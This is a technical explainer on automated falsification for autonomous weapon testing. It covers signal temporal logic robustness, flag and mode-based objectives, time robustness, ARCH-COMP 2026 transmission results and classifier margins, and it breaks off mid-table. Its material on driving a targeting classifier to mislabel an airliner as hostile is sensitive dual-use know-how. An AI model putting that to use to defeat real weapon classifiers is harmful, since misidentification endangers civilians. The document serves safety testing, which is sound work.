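# Search objectives for wrong-target engagements and other yes-or-no failures in autonomous weapon testing

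## Why a yes-or-no failure leaves an automated search without guidance

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Before a military fields such a weapon, testers need to know which conditions would lead it to attack the wrong thing. Live trials are slow and cover few conditions, so testers also use simulation, where a program can vary the weather, the sensor noise and the behaviour of every object in the scene over thousands of runs. The program can also use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. Engineers call this falsification, an automated search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. The system under test is the autonomous system, including its sensors and software.

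Falsification suits requirements about measurable quantities, such as staying five metres clear of an obstacle. Every run then yields a number for how close it came to a violation, and the search can try to reduce that number. A weapon firing on an airliner is a discrete engagement failure, one that either occurs or does not. A thousand runs in which the weapon held fire all give the search the same result, however near some of them came to firing, so the difficulty is deciding what should guide the search.

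### What counts as a wrong engagement

Wrong-target engagements belong to a wider class of event that US policy calls an "unintended engagement". The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines this as the use of force on people or things that those in command or at the controls "did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Collateral damage comes in degrees, so not every unintended engagement is a yes-or-no failure. Some also don't involve the wrong class of object, such as a strike on an enemy vehicle that nobody meant to strike. Firing on something of a protected or friendly class is the part of the definition that is hard to measure by degree.

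Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job. It expressly does not mean making a weapon that never engages. The causes of failure listed in the directive include jamming, spoofing, decoys, coding errors, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations, which make a reasonable first list of what a simulator should vary. When developers change a weapon's software after its initial operational testing, the directive calls for automated tools such as modelling and simulation wherever feasible.

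This wording dates from 25 January 2023 and may be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In a letter to the defense secretary that month, US senator Gallego (2026) treated the 2023 directive as current policy and asked what would offset the risks of a revision that compressed testing. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still treated the update as pending on 24 July. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No reissue had been confirmed by early December 2026, so the 2023 definition is the one to use, but anyone who needs the binding text should check for a newer version.

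*'Incorrect targeting' cited in US jet crash* (The Daily News, 2026) reports that a US F-16 went down in the Middle East on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, by another American aircraft. This was a real category error because the target was a friendly aircraft, but the investigation is still open and the event does not show an autonomous weapon failing.

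### The search loop

A falsification tool has four parts that run in a loop. The simulator takes an input, meaning whatever the tester allows to vary, and records what the system did. The requirement is a formula that the record either satisfies or violates. The objective turns the record into a score, and the optimiser uses the scores of past runs to pick the next input.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) defines the task as finding, for a model M and a requirement φ, an input signal u whose output M(u) violates φ. The search tool needs only the model's inputs and outputs, which helps when the system contains a neural network or a supplier's sealed software. The search stops when it finds a violation or uses up its budget of runs. A violation is concrete evidence that something needs fixing, but finding none within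 the budget proves very little, because the tool has tried only some of the possible inputs.

Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification*, illustrate the loop with a car. The input is the throttle setting over time, the output is the car's speed, and the requirement is that the speed never exceeds 120. They hold the throttle constant within each of several time segments, which reduces the input to a short list of numbers. The score of a run is 120 minus the peak speed. If one run peaks at 90 and another, with more throttle, peaks at 110, their scores are 30 and 10, and this drop guides the optimiser towards more throttle. The search ends when a score falls below zero, because the car has then broken the limit.

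The optimiser can be any of several standard algorithms. Simulated annealing makes random moves and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Nelder-Mead shifts a small cluster of trial points away from the worst of them. CMA-ES draws a population of inputs and moves the next population towards the inputs that scored better. Breach and S-TaLiRo, the two established tools that Ernst and colleagues name, offer a choice of such methods and accept models in Simulink, a format common in industry. All of these algorithms depend on some runs scoring better than others.

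### How a requirement becomes a number

The score usually comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time. An STL requirement starts from inequalities, such as "distance greater than 5", and combines them with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", the last two over a stated stretch of time. The robustness of a run is a number whose sign shows whether the run met the requirement and whose size shows by how much. Zhang and colleagues set out the standard rules for computing it, written here with ρ for robustness:

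| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f > c (a predicate) | f − c at that moment |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A, over an interval | the lowest value of ρ(A) in the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | the highest value of ρ(A) in the interval |

When two conditions are joined by "and", the combined score is the lower of the two. "Always" joins a condition at every moment with "and", so its score is the lowest over time. "Eventually" joins the moments with "or", so its score is the highest. A positive score means the run met the requirement, and a negative score means the run violated it. A score of zero doesn't show which happened. This version measures distance in signal values, while others measure time, such as how long before a deadline the required event took place.

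Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, supply a suitable requirement. They study an automatic braking system that detects obstacles with a camera and an image classifier, and they ask whether the car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle ahead. Take two invented runs with four distance readings each:

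| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Lowest margin over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance in metres | 20 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Run B, distance in metres | 20 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

For run A the predicate gives 15, 9, 4 and 7, and "always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is 4. For run B it gives 15, 7, 1 and 5, so the robustness is 1. Both runs pass, so a pass-or-fail test could not distinguish them, but run B's lower robustness makes it the better place to look for a collision. If the third reading in run B had been 3 metres, the robustness would have been −2 and the search would have succeeded.

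The remaining rules, for "eventually" and "and", apply to the same readings. A second requirement could be that the gap eventually reopens to more than 11 metres within the last two readings. "Eventually" takes the higher score, so run A, with −2 and 1, gets 1, and run B, with −5 and −1, gets −1. "And" takes the lower of the scores for the two requirements. Run A gets 1, the lower of 4 and 1, while run B gets −1, the lower of 1 and −1, and so now fails by one metre.

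In the braking example, the likely source of trouble is a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. But a car that fails to recognise an obstacle brakes late and loses stopping distance, and the requirement is defined in terms of that distance. A requirement about which class of object a weapon may attack has no built-in way to convert a classification error into a measurable quantity such as distance.

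### A requirement with two scores

The weapon's requirement is that, at all times, if the system engages a target, the target's true class is hostile. The true class is what the simulator placed in the scene. If the requirement used the weapon's own label instead, a weapon that attacks only what it labels hostile would always satisfy it, even when it attacked an airliner it had mislabeled.

In logic, "if A then B" is the same as "not A, or B". Zhang and colleagues report that most industrial specifications take this form, pairing a trigger with a response. In their example, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4000 revolutions per minute. Both halves are inequalities on measured quantities, so the "or" rule can be applied to two real numbers. The weapon's requirement instead has Boolean signals for both halves, and these are only true or false at each moment.

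What robustness should a Boolean signal have? The rules assign minus infinity to the constant "false". "True" is "not false", so it gets plus infinity. Four cases cover every moment of a run:

| System engages? | True class hostile? | Score of "not engaging, or hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | larger of +∞ and −∞ = +∞ |
| No | Yes | larger of +∞ and +∞ = +∞ |
| Yes | Yes | larger of −∞ and +∞ = +∞ |
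| Yes | No | larger of −∞ and −∞ = −∞ |

The "always" operator then takes the lowest score in the run, so a run scores −∞ if it contains a wrong engagement and +∞ otherwise.

The search would still lack guidance if the scores were finite. A tester could code true as 1 and false as 0, and replace each Boolean signal with the predicate "greater than 0.5". The same arithmetic would then give every safe run 0.5 and every failed run −0.5, so there would still be only two scores.

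Engineers call such a region a plateau. The objective has the same value for every input in it, so the search has no basis for ranking them. A run in which the weapon recognises the airliner immediately and consistently scores +∞, and so does a run in which a little more glare would have led it to fire. In the search procedure that Zhang and colleagues print, the lowest score so far starts at infinity and is replaced only when a run scores lower, which no safe run can do on this requirement. The optimiser therefore accumulates inputs with identical scores, and its next choice depends on how it breaks ties rather than on how the weapon behaved.

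Cleverer search does not escape the problem if it feeds on the same score. The method of Ernst and colleagues builds an input one time segment at a time and keeps the best opening before it moves on. With five segments and ten possible settings for each, there are 100,000 complete inputs, but the staged search has only 50 choices to compare. The saving is large, and Ernst and colleagues found that it could improve performance dramatically on some realistic car models. It depends on being able to recognise a promising opening, such as one in which the car is already going fast. When every opening that stops short of a wrong engagement scores the same, there is no best one to keep. (All of this work concerns cars. That it carries over to weapons is an inference from the rules of the logic, which are indifferent to what the signals describe, and not a result that anyone obtained on a weapon.)

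The requirement is also weak because a weapon could satisfy it by never engaging anything, and the Department of Defense directive rules out that reading of safety. Testers would also need to require that the weapon eventually engages when the target is hostile.

The table also shows how testers could give the search a slope to follow. Suppose the object is an airliner throughout, so "hostile" stays at −∞ and the "or" rule returns the value of "not engaging". If testers replaced that yes-or-no value with a graded measure of how close the weapon is to engaging, the safe runs would no longer tie. Grading "hostile" instead would not help, because "not engaging" would still be +∞ in every safe run, and the rule would return +∞ each time. A graded quantity that the search follows in place of the yes-or-no failure is called a surrogate objective.

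### A toy example

A simple numerical example, with parameters not taken from any real system, illustrates this. The object in view is an airliner, and a single disturbance, x, represents everything that makes it look like something else. The example's operational distribution, meaning the assumed probabilities of the conditions the system will meet in use, is the standard normal distribution of x, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier margin is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Here the margin is 4 − x, so a wrong engagement occurs when x exceeds 4 and the margin drops below zero.

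A standard normal variable exceeds 4 with probability of about 3.17 in 100,000. If testers draw x from this distribution and run the simulation 10,000 times, they will see 0.32 failures on average and have a 73 per cent chance of seeing none. They would need about 95,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. After 10,000 runs without a failure, they could not tell whether the run closest to failing was at x = 2 or x = 3.9, because the yes-or-no outcome alone does not record how close each run came.

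A search that uses the margin needs only two runs to determine which way to move x. The margin is 3 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, and a straight line through those points reaches zero at x = 4. A few more runs complete the search. The yes-or-no outcome of the first two runs is "no wrong engagement" in both cases, so it gives no direction.

The toy example makes the margin look more useful than it would be in a real weapon. Its margin falls in a straight line and crosses zero exactly where the weapon fires, whereas a real weapon has trackers, rules and perhaps a human supervisor between the classifier's label and the shot.

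It also makes uniform random search look better than it is. This method, the usual baseline, draws test inputs evenly from the allowed range with no objective. If the allowed range of x ran from −6 to 6, one draw in six would land above 4, and uniform search would find the failure almost at once. But its hit rate would be useless as an estimate of risk, because it ignores how improbable such values are. The advantage also disappears as the number of disturbances needed for a failure grows. If a failure needed ten independent disturbances, each in the top sixth of its range, uniform search would find it about once in 60 million runs.

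Testers have four ways to deal with the plateau. They can restate the requirement as a distance, so that a safe run is scored by how far some measured quantity was from the point at which the weapon would have wrongly fired. They can use the classifier's margin as a surrogate objective and drive it towards zero. They can search using only the yes-or-no outcome, as some forms of adaptive stress testing do when looking for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Or they can estimate the probability of failure with methods such as importance sampling, which draws test cases from a distribution where failures are common and then reweights them to recover the true rate.

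## Deriving a distance from the requirement itself

Restating the requirement as a distance is based on the idea that a yes-or-no event is usually the last step of a longer calculation. A weapon fires on an airliner because the score for "hostile" passed a threshold, the label held for long enough, the airliner came within range and nobody called off the attack. Each condition involves quantities that vary by degree, even though the command to fire is only on or off. On this view, the plateau comes from how testers wrote the requirement. They can recover a slope by rewriting it in terms of those quantities, or by changing the rules that turn it into a score.

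The change affects only the search. Testers still judge every run by the original requirement, so a new score cannot create a false failure. It can only help the search find a violation sooner or misdirect it.

### Replacing a flag with the condition behind it

People who test ordinary software have dealt with this problem for decades. A flag is a variable that can only be true or false. Suppose a program sets a flag to true when a number n is below 4, and many lines later runs some code only if the flag is true. A search tool trying to reach that code gets "false" for both n = 100 and n = 10, so it can't tell that smaller numbers are better. Harman's slides, *Testability Transformation*, describe the result as a plateau on which the search may do no better than random testing. *FlagRemover* (2011) reports the same for search-based testing in general.

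The solution is to rewrite the program. *Testability transformation* (Harman, Hu and colleagues, 2004) defines a testability transformation as a change to source code that helps a tool generate test data for the original program. Its example is an algorithm that removes flags. In the program above, the later line would test "n is below 4" directly, and n − 4 would then measure the distance to success: 96 for n = 100 and 6 for n = 10. The rewritten program only has to guide the search, and testers run the inputs the search finds on the original program.

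A weapon's internal "cleared to engage" signal is a flag in this sense. If its software turns the signal on when the hostile score exceeds 0.9 and the range is below 8 kilometres, then in a run where the signal stayed off, a search could still reduce any shortfall in the score and any excess in the range. Flags are harder to handle when a program sets them inside a loop, as a tracker does when it updates its clearance with every camera frame. *FlagRemover* deals with this case, which earlier methods had left open. Arcuri and Galeotti (2021), in *Enhancing Search-Based Testing With Testability Transformations For Existing APIs*, still describe the flag problem as common, and they add transformations for calls to widely used library functions.

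The same choice arises when engineers write requirements. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) starts with requirements drawn as Simulink block diagrams, which output 1 while the system complies and 0 when it does not. Engineers know how to draw these diagrams, but the output has the same plateau. The method therefore translates the diagram into STL, working backwards from the output.

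Whether the score changes gradually depends on how far back through the diagram the translation goes. One example requires engine speed and vehicle speed to stay below their limits. If the translation goes back to the two speeds, the score can take many values. If it stops at the diagram's final signal and only requires that signal not to be zero, the formula is true in exactly the same runs, but the score has only two possible values. Sometimes the translation has to stop early, for instance at a feedback loop that matches no known template.

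Lidén Eddeland and colleagues translated requirements at Volvo Cars into formulas, 58 for a model of an electric car's motor and 36 for a model of its battery. The motor formulas averaged 61 operators, and the largest had 336. Volvo now runs falsification on both models continuously. The lesson for weapon testing is to record the quantities used to compute the clearance signal as well as the signal itself.

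### Counting the mode changes that remain

Some conditions matter only at certain stages. For example, a weapon does not check whether an object is in range until it has classified the object. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, handle this by treating the system as a set of modes, where each change between modes has a trigger condition called a guard. The distance to a forbidden mode is then a pair of numbers. The first is the smallest number of mode changes needed to reach it, and the second is the distance to the guard of the next change along that path.

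They compare pairs in dictionary order. The pair with fewer mode changes left is closer to failure, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal.

Take an invented weapon that goes through four modes: track, classify, authorise and engage. It moves from track to classify when track quality exceeds 0.8, from classify to authorise when the hostile score exceeds 0.9, and from authorise to engage when the range falls below 8 kilometres. The only object in the scene is an airliner, so the requirement is that the weapon never enters the engage mode. Four safe runs might look like this:

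| Run | Last mode reached | Closest it came to the next guard | Pair | Pair without guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Track | Track quality 0.70 | (3, 0.10) | (3, 0) |
| B | Classify | Hostile score 0.55 | (2, 0.35) | (2, 0) |
| C | Classify | Hostile score 0.85 | (2, 0.05) | (2, 0) |
| D | Authorise | Range 8.5 km | (1, 0.50) | (1, 0) |

The yes-or-no requirement gives all four runs the same score, while the pairs rank D as closest to a wrong engagement, followed by C, B and A. Run A ranks last because it still had three mode changes left, even though it was only 0.10 from its next guard, closer than B or D. Dictionary order also avoids comparing kilometres with classifier scores, because in a single chain of modes, two runs with the same number of changes left are in the same mode and have the same next guard.

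The last column follows a simpler version that Abbas and colleagues propose for cases where the guards are unavailable or would take too much computation. It counts only mode changes, so runs B and C now tie, although C came much closer to authorisation. The distance now drops each time a run gets one mode further and stays flat in between, where before it had a single plateau.

To search on pairs, they use a random walk through the inputs. The walk always moves to a run with a better score and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that shrinks as the score worsens. It uses one scale for worsening by a mode and another for worsening in distance. The experiments repeated each search 100 times with at most 1,000 simulations per search. On the two hardest requirements of a navigation benchmark, the number of searches that found a failure was:

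| Requirement | Full pair | Mode count without guards | Uniform random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 63 | 68 | 34 |
| Navigation 5 | 38 | 47 | 5 |

All of the methods succeeded every time on three easier requirements. The software could not extract the guards from a model of a car's automatic transmission, so only the simpler version ran on that model. This version beat random search by 93 to 86 on one requirement and by 94 to 55 on another, and neither method ever falsified a third.

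Counting modes clearly helped on the harder problems, but measuring the distance to the guards brought no visible benefit. The simpler version did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance. This is weak evidence that a weapon tester could ignore the guards. Once a run is in the right mode, both versions measure ordinary distance to the forbidden region, so the score can still improve gradually as the run gets closer. When the requirement is that a weapon never enter the engage mode, entering that mode is already the failure, so the search has no final stage where that distance could guide it.

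How much a staircase helps depends on how evenly its steps divide the difficulty. In the earlier toy example, the weapon fires on the airliner when the disturbance x exceeds 4. Suppose the weapon also changes mode at x = 2 and at x = 3. About one draw in 44 exceeds 2, about one in 17 of those exceeds 3, and about one in 43 of those exceeds 4. A search that could keep each step it gained would need roughly 100 draws, compared with about 31,600 for one that waited for a single draw above 4. The steps save almost nothing if nearly every run reaches the earlier modes, as would happen if the weapon tracked and classified any aircraft in view. The hard part is then getting the classifier to mistake an airliner for a target, and the search can use the classifier's own score to measure progress towards that.

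### Measuring how far an event missed in time

An event can also come close to happening at the wrong time. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) gives the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that takes 1 millisecond and one that takes 9.99 both meet the requirement, and the standard rules give them the same score. Time robustness, which the paper adopts from earlier work, measures how far an event could shift in time before the verdict changed.

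Averaged STL, a version of signal temporal logic, adds operators that average over deadlines. The "averaged eventually" operator checks whether the airbag operated by each deadline from 0 to 10 milliseconds and averages the results, rather than checking only the 10-millisecond deadline. If a working airbag counts as 1, the airbag that takes 1 millisecond meets nine-tenths of the deadlines and scores 0.9, while the slow one scores 0.001. The operators keep positive and negative scores separate because they could otherwise cancel out, and a positive average would no longer prove that the run had met the requirement.

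The method also works when the failure is something happening too early. One of Akazaki and Hasuo's test requirements is that a car must not reach fourth gear in the first 4 seconds. The standard rules score a run that reaches fourth gear at 4.6 seconds as no closer to failure than one that never does. Akazaki and Hasuo add an averaged condition that lowers the score the earlier the car reaches fourth gear within the first 10 seconds. A run that reaches it at 9 seconds then scores 0.83 and one that reaches it at 4.6 seconds scores 0.1, so the search can gradually make the gear change earlier. Any run that violates the new requirement also violates the old one.

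They compared the two versions in searches of up to 1,000 simulations:

| Failure to find | Success with standard STL | Success with averaged STL |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth gear within 4 seconds | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Fourth gear within 5 seconds | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Leaving a gear within 0.8 seconds of entering it | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Leaving a gear within 2 seconds of entering it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

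These are among the best results for recovering a slope from purely discrete signals, but the gains came on the hard versions of the problems. On the easiest, leaving a gear within 2 seconds, the averaged version needed 43 simulations on average, compared with 27 for the standard version.

A wrong engagement does not fit this pattern directly. The gear method works because many safe runs do reach fourth gear, only too late, whereas firing on an airliner is a failure at any time. In a safe run there is no shot whose timing the search could change. (The gear method has the same blind spot, since every run that stays out of fourth gear for the full 10 seconds scores 1.)

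Time is a more useful measure for the events that lead up to a shot. Suppose a weapon clears a target to be fired on only after labelling it hostile for 3 seconds without a break. A run that mislabelled the airliner for 2.6 seconds was 0.4 seconds short of clearance, while one that mislabelled it for 0.2 seconds was 2.8 seconds short. Testers could score a supervisor's abort order in the same way, by the time left between the order and the last moment at which it would have stopped the launch. Both measures need only a log of timestamped events.

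### Adding up conditions instead of taking the worst

The standard rules also lose information when a requirement has several parts, because "and" keeps only the lowest score. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues test an alternative called valued Booleans, which pair true or false with a non-negative number for how strongly that verdict holds. Under the "additive" rules, two true conditions with strengths x and y combine to 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. Strengths of 4 and 1 give 0.8, and if the 4 falls to 2, the result falls to 0.67. The standard rule gives 1 both times, so it doesn't show the progress toward a failure. If both conditions are false, the additive rules add their strengths.

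Under the additive rules, a long stretch in which the system is very safe can outweigh a brief moment in which it nearly fails, so the search may pass over a near miss that the standard rule would have caught.

Their experiments include a third scoring rule as a baseline: 100 for every safe run and −100 for every failure, which amounts to the bare yes-or-no outcome. Each search had up to 1,000 simulations, and the gear requirements came from Akazaki and Hasuo, apart from the five-part schedule:

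| Failure to find | Standard | Additive | Yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth gear within 4 seconds | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fourth gear within 5 seconds | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Leaving a gear within 1 second of entering it | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| A five-part schedule of gears | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The arithmetic explains both the success and the failures. In the five-part problem, the search had to get the car into particular gears during five stretches of one run. Each moment in the wrong gear counts as a false condition of fixed strength, and false conditions add up, so the score is proportional to the total time spent in the wrong gear. The search can reduce that time bit by bit. For "never in fourth gear", every safe run complies at every moment with the same fixed strength, so all safe runs get the same score and the plateau remains.

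On the fourth-gear problem, averaged STL succeeded in 17 of 20 searches, while additive scoring succeeded in none. The comparison is not exact because the two teams used different search software, but the information missing from additive scoring was evidently timing.

"Never engage an airliner" has the same form as "never in fourth gear", so additive scoring would not help with the requirement as written. It might help if testers listed the conditions for a wrong engagement, such as a stable track, a hostile label, a valid range and no abort. The score could then reflect how many of these conditions a run met and for how long, even if each was only true or false.

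The scale problem arises when testers combine conditions measured in different units. An example is Zhang and colleagues' requirement that a car's speed exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At 3,000 revolutions and a speed of 50, the engine condition scores 1,000 and the speed condition scores 30, and the "or" rule keeps the larger score. Engine speed alone therefore guides the search until the engine is very close to 4,000 revolutions. By then the car has probably sped up, but a violation also requires it to be moving slowly. In a weapon, a shortfall of 500 metres in range would hide a shortfall of 0.35 in a classifier score in the same way.

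ForeSee, a falsification tool, avoids this with a measure called QB-robustness, which combines numerical scores with true-or-false verdicts and never compares the numbers of different parts of a formula (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). A tree search tries different choices of which parts to score numerically, and the optimiser CMA-ES improves those scores. But if every part of the requirement is only true or false, no choice of parts gives the optimiser a slope to follow.

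### Gear changes in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems, includes a standard model of an automatic transmission whose inputs are the throttle and the brake. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same model as its running example. Four of the model's requirements, AT51 to AT54, are entirely discrete because their formulas depend only on which gear is engaged. Each covers one gear, from first to fourth, and requires the transmission to stay in that gear for 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into it.

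Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams ran their own tools, and the organisers checked the submitted failures with a separate program where they could. In the free-input setting, each team could choose how to describe the variation of throttle and brake over time. In the constrained setting, the format was fixed, and throttle and brake stayed constant between jumps, which could occur at most once every five seconds.

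The table shows the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in the successful trials in brackets:

| Tool and inputs | AT51 | AT52 | AT53 | AT54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random, free | 1 (923) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (18.6) | 3 (932) |
| ARIsTEO, free | 0 | 10 (3.5) | 10 (3.7) | 10 (739.5) |
| ATheNA, free | 5 (390.2) | 10 (34.6) | 10 (61.2) | 0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, free | 0 | 10 (6.3) | 10 (19.7) | 6 (1,008.3) |
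| Uniform random, constrained | 10 (20.5) | 10 (74.1) | 10 (1.5) | 10 (47.9) |
| ARIsTEO, constrained | 10 (13.5) | 10 (8.5) | 10 (1.7) | 10 (31.4) |
| ATheNA, constrained | 10 (85.9) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (13.1) | 10 (119.0) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, constrained | 10 (10.1) | 10 (67.8) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (37.4) |
| ForeSee, constrained | 10 (34.0) | 10 (51.2) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (40.4) |

The published results for free inputs also list ten successes out of ten for ForeSee on AT51, compared with one for random search. But ForeSee's results for every transmission requirement are identical under free and constrained inputs, down to the decimals of the averages, which is very unlikely for two separate sets of random trials. Khandait and colleagues say that two other tools, CRLFal and FlexiFal, ran only with constrained inputs and that their results are repeated under free inputs. They don't say this about ForeSee,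 but the same thing probably happened, so its ten successes are poor evidence that QB-robustness solves AT51 with free inputs. With constrained inputs, random search found the same failure in fewer simulations.

Ψ-TaLiRo's zero also needs a caveat, because its search method, ConBO-LS, shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the transmission requirements, while other tools could run that many for each requirement.

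Constraining the inputs has the largest effect in the table. On AT51 with free inputs, uniform random search found one failure in about 14,400 simulations, counting the nine trials that used up their budgets. With constrained inputs it needed about 20 simulations per failure, so failures were some 700 times more common. No change of objective in these results had nearly as large an effect. Part-X, another Ψ-TaLiRo method, which also puts bounds on the share of inputs that fail, went from no successes on AT51 with free inputs to ten with constrained inputs.

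This is probably because constrained inputs can change abruptly, while Ψ-TaLiRo's free inputs moved smoothly from one value to the next. A sudden change of throttle seems more likely to make a car shift out of a gear it has just entered. Khandait and colleagues do not test this explanation. Constrained inputs also do not always make failures easier to find. On AT52, random search needed an average of 74 simulations with constrained inputs, compared with 4 with free inputs.

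Objectives still made some difference once the inputs were fixed. CRLFal trains its search by reinforcement learning, with moment-by-moment rewards for behaviour that contributes to a violation. It needed 13 simulations on AT52, compared with 74 for random search, but 41 on AT51, compared with 20 for random search. ARIsTEO, which also did well on AT52, builds a fast approximate model from a few simulations, searches that model and checks the results on the real one. The approximate model is linear and may predict in-between values for a gear signal that is really on or off, which would give the search a slope that the real transmission lacks.

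ATheNA averages the formula's robustness with a score written by an engineer, and the team sets the weights according to its confidence in each. In its entry, the team doubted robustness for AT51 and AT54 and gave it a weight of zero. After studying the model, the team aimed the AT51 search at throttle settings near 35, 0 and 50 per cent with heavy braking. With free inputs, this search succeeded in five of ten trials. On AT54, the search using the engineers' score failed every time, while random search succeeded three times.

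Someone testing a weapon must similarly choose whether glare can appear between one camera frame and the next, how sharply an airliner can turn, and how often jamming can start and stop. These choices could matter more than the objective. A sensible first step is to run uniform random search with several input formats, because otherwise testers may credit a new objective for gains that came from easier inputs. The format that makes failures easiest to find isn't necessarily the right one, since it may allow abrupt changes that are physically impossible.

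### When the modes are hidden

Most of these methods depend on access to the system's internals. Counting mode changes requires a list of modes, and replacing a flag requires knowing the condition that set it. But a supplier may deliver sealed software, and an image classifier has no modes or readable conditions.

The objection is weaker for the software around the classifier. Rules about range, timing and authorisation usually consist of explicit thresholds, and a military buyer could require a log of them as a condition of purchase. Some mode changes are also visible from outside, such as a sensor turning towards an object or a launcher powering up. Even a mode count that ignores guards would then give the search some steps to follow.

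Testers can also try to learn the modes from recorded runs. Kötz and Åkesson (2026), in *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification*, cut each run into pieces where the behaviour seems to switch. One neural network sorts the pieces into modes, and others learn how the system moves within each mode. The method then estimates the guards from the system's state when it switches. The resulting stand-in for the simulator takes little compute to run and has slopes a search can follow, at least while the sequence of modes stays the same. The method checks any failure found in the stand-in against the original simulator.

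They tested the method on a line of five cars, four of which switch between modes to keep their distance from the car in front. With only 20 simulations per search, it consistently found violations of four of the six requirements. Twenty simulations were too few to consistently find violations of the other two.

For wrong engagements, the difficulty is a lack of data. Learning even a straight-line guard takes at least as many independent examples of a mode change as the system's state has dimensions. In the car experiment, the learned model left out a braking mode that the cars never entered. Similarly, safe runs with an airliner contain no examples of the weapon engaging it. Testers could learn the final guard from runs in which the weapon correctly engages hostile targets, provided the weapon applies the same rule to every object it has labelled hostile, but they could not learn from those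 runs what makes the weapon label an airliner hostile.

That question concerns the classifier, which has no further modes to count and no written condition to substitute. If the supplier exposes the classifier's scores, the search can follow the classifier margin, which is the only graded quantity left.

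## Using the classifier's own margin as the objective

An image classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. It mislabels an airliner as a bomber when the bomber logit exceeds the airliner logit. Before that happens, the gap between the two narrows gradually while the label stays the same. Many people who test classifiers therefore treat this gap, the classifier margin, as the natural search objective. They can compute it for every input the classifier scores, without knowing anything about the trackers and rules around the classifier.

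The search in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) is typical. It looks for images whose margin, calculated from the classifier's confidence in each class, is below zero.

### Four versions of the margin

The confidences usually come from softmax, a function that turns logits into positive numbers adding up to 1. If z(j) is the logit for class j, its confidence p(j) is e^z(j) divided by the sum of e^z(r) over all classes r. Testers can measure the margin on the confidences or on the logits. They can also measure how much the input must change before the label does, or how many of several classifiers get the label wrong. In the table, y is the correct class and x is the input:

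| Version | Formula | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax margin | p(y) − the highest p(j) for any other class j | Confidences for all classes |
| Logit margin | z(y) − the highest z(j) for any other class j | Logits, or unrounded confidences |
| Boundary distance | The size of the smallest change δ for which x + δ gets a label other than y | Control of the input, plus either the network's gradients or many label queries |
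| Ensemble disagreement | The number of classifiers that reject y, divided by the number of classifiers | Several separately trained classifiers, but only their labels |

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, treat finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label as the basic problem in attacking a classifier. The size of that perturbation is the distance to the decision boundary, where the label switches. If the logit margin fell at a constant rate, this distance would be the margin divided by the rate. Suppose two airliner images both have a logit margin of 6, and each unit of glare reduces the first margin by 2 but the second by only 0.5. The boundary is then 3 units away for the first image and 12 for the second, even though their logit margins are equal. The drawback of using this distance is that the tester has to find or estimate the boundary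 again for every input.

The ensemble formula counts votes against the true class, which the simulator provides. Counting only disagreement among the members would give zero when they all made the same mistake. With five classifiers, the count has only six possible values, so the objective again changes in steps unless testers average the members' logit margins instead. A more serious problem is that the weapon may contain only one classifier, and the other ensemble members may fail on different inputs.

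### Why confidence levels off

Take an invented classifier with three classes: airliner, bomber and drone. The object is an airliner, and its logit stays at 14 while worsening conditions raise the bomber logit:

| Run | Logits (airliner, bomber, drone) | Logit margin | Airliner confidence | Softmax margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 2, 0 | 12 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 |
| B | 14, 5, 0 | 9 | 0.99988 | 0.99975 |
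| C | 14, 8, 0 | 6 | 0.99753 | 0.99505 |
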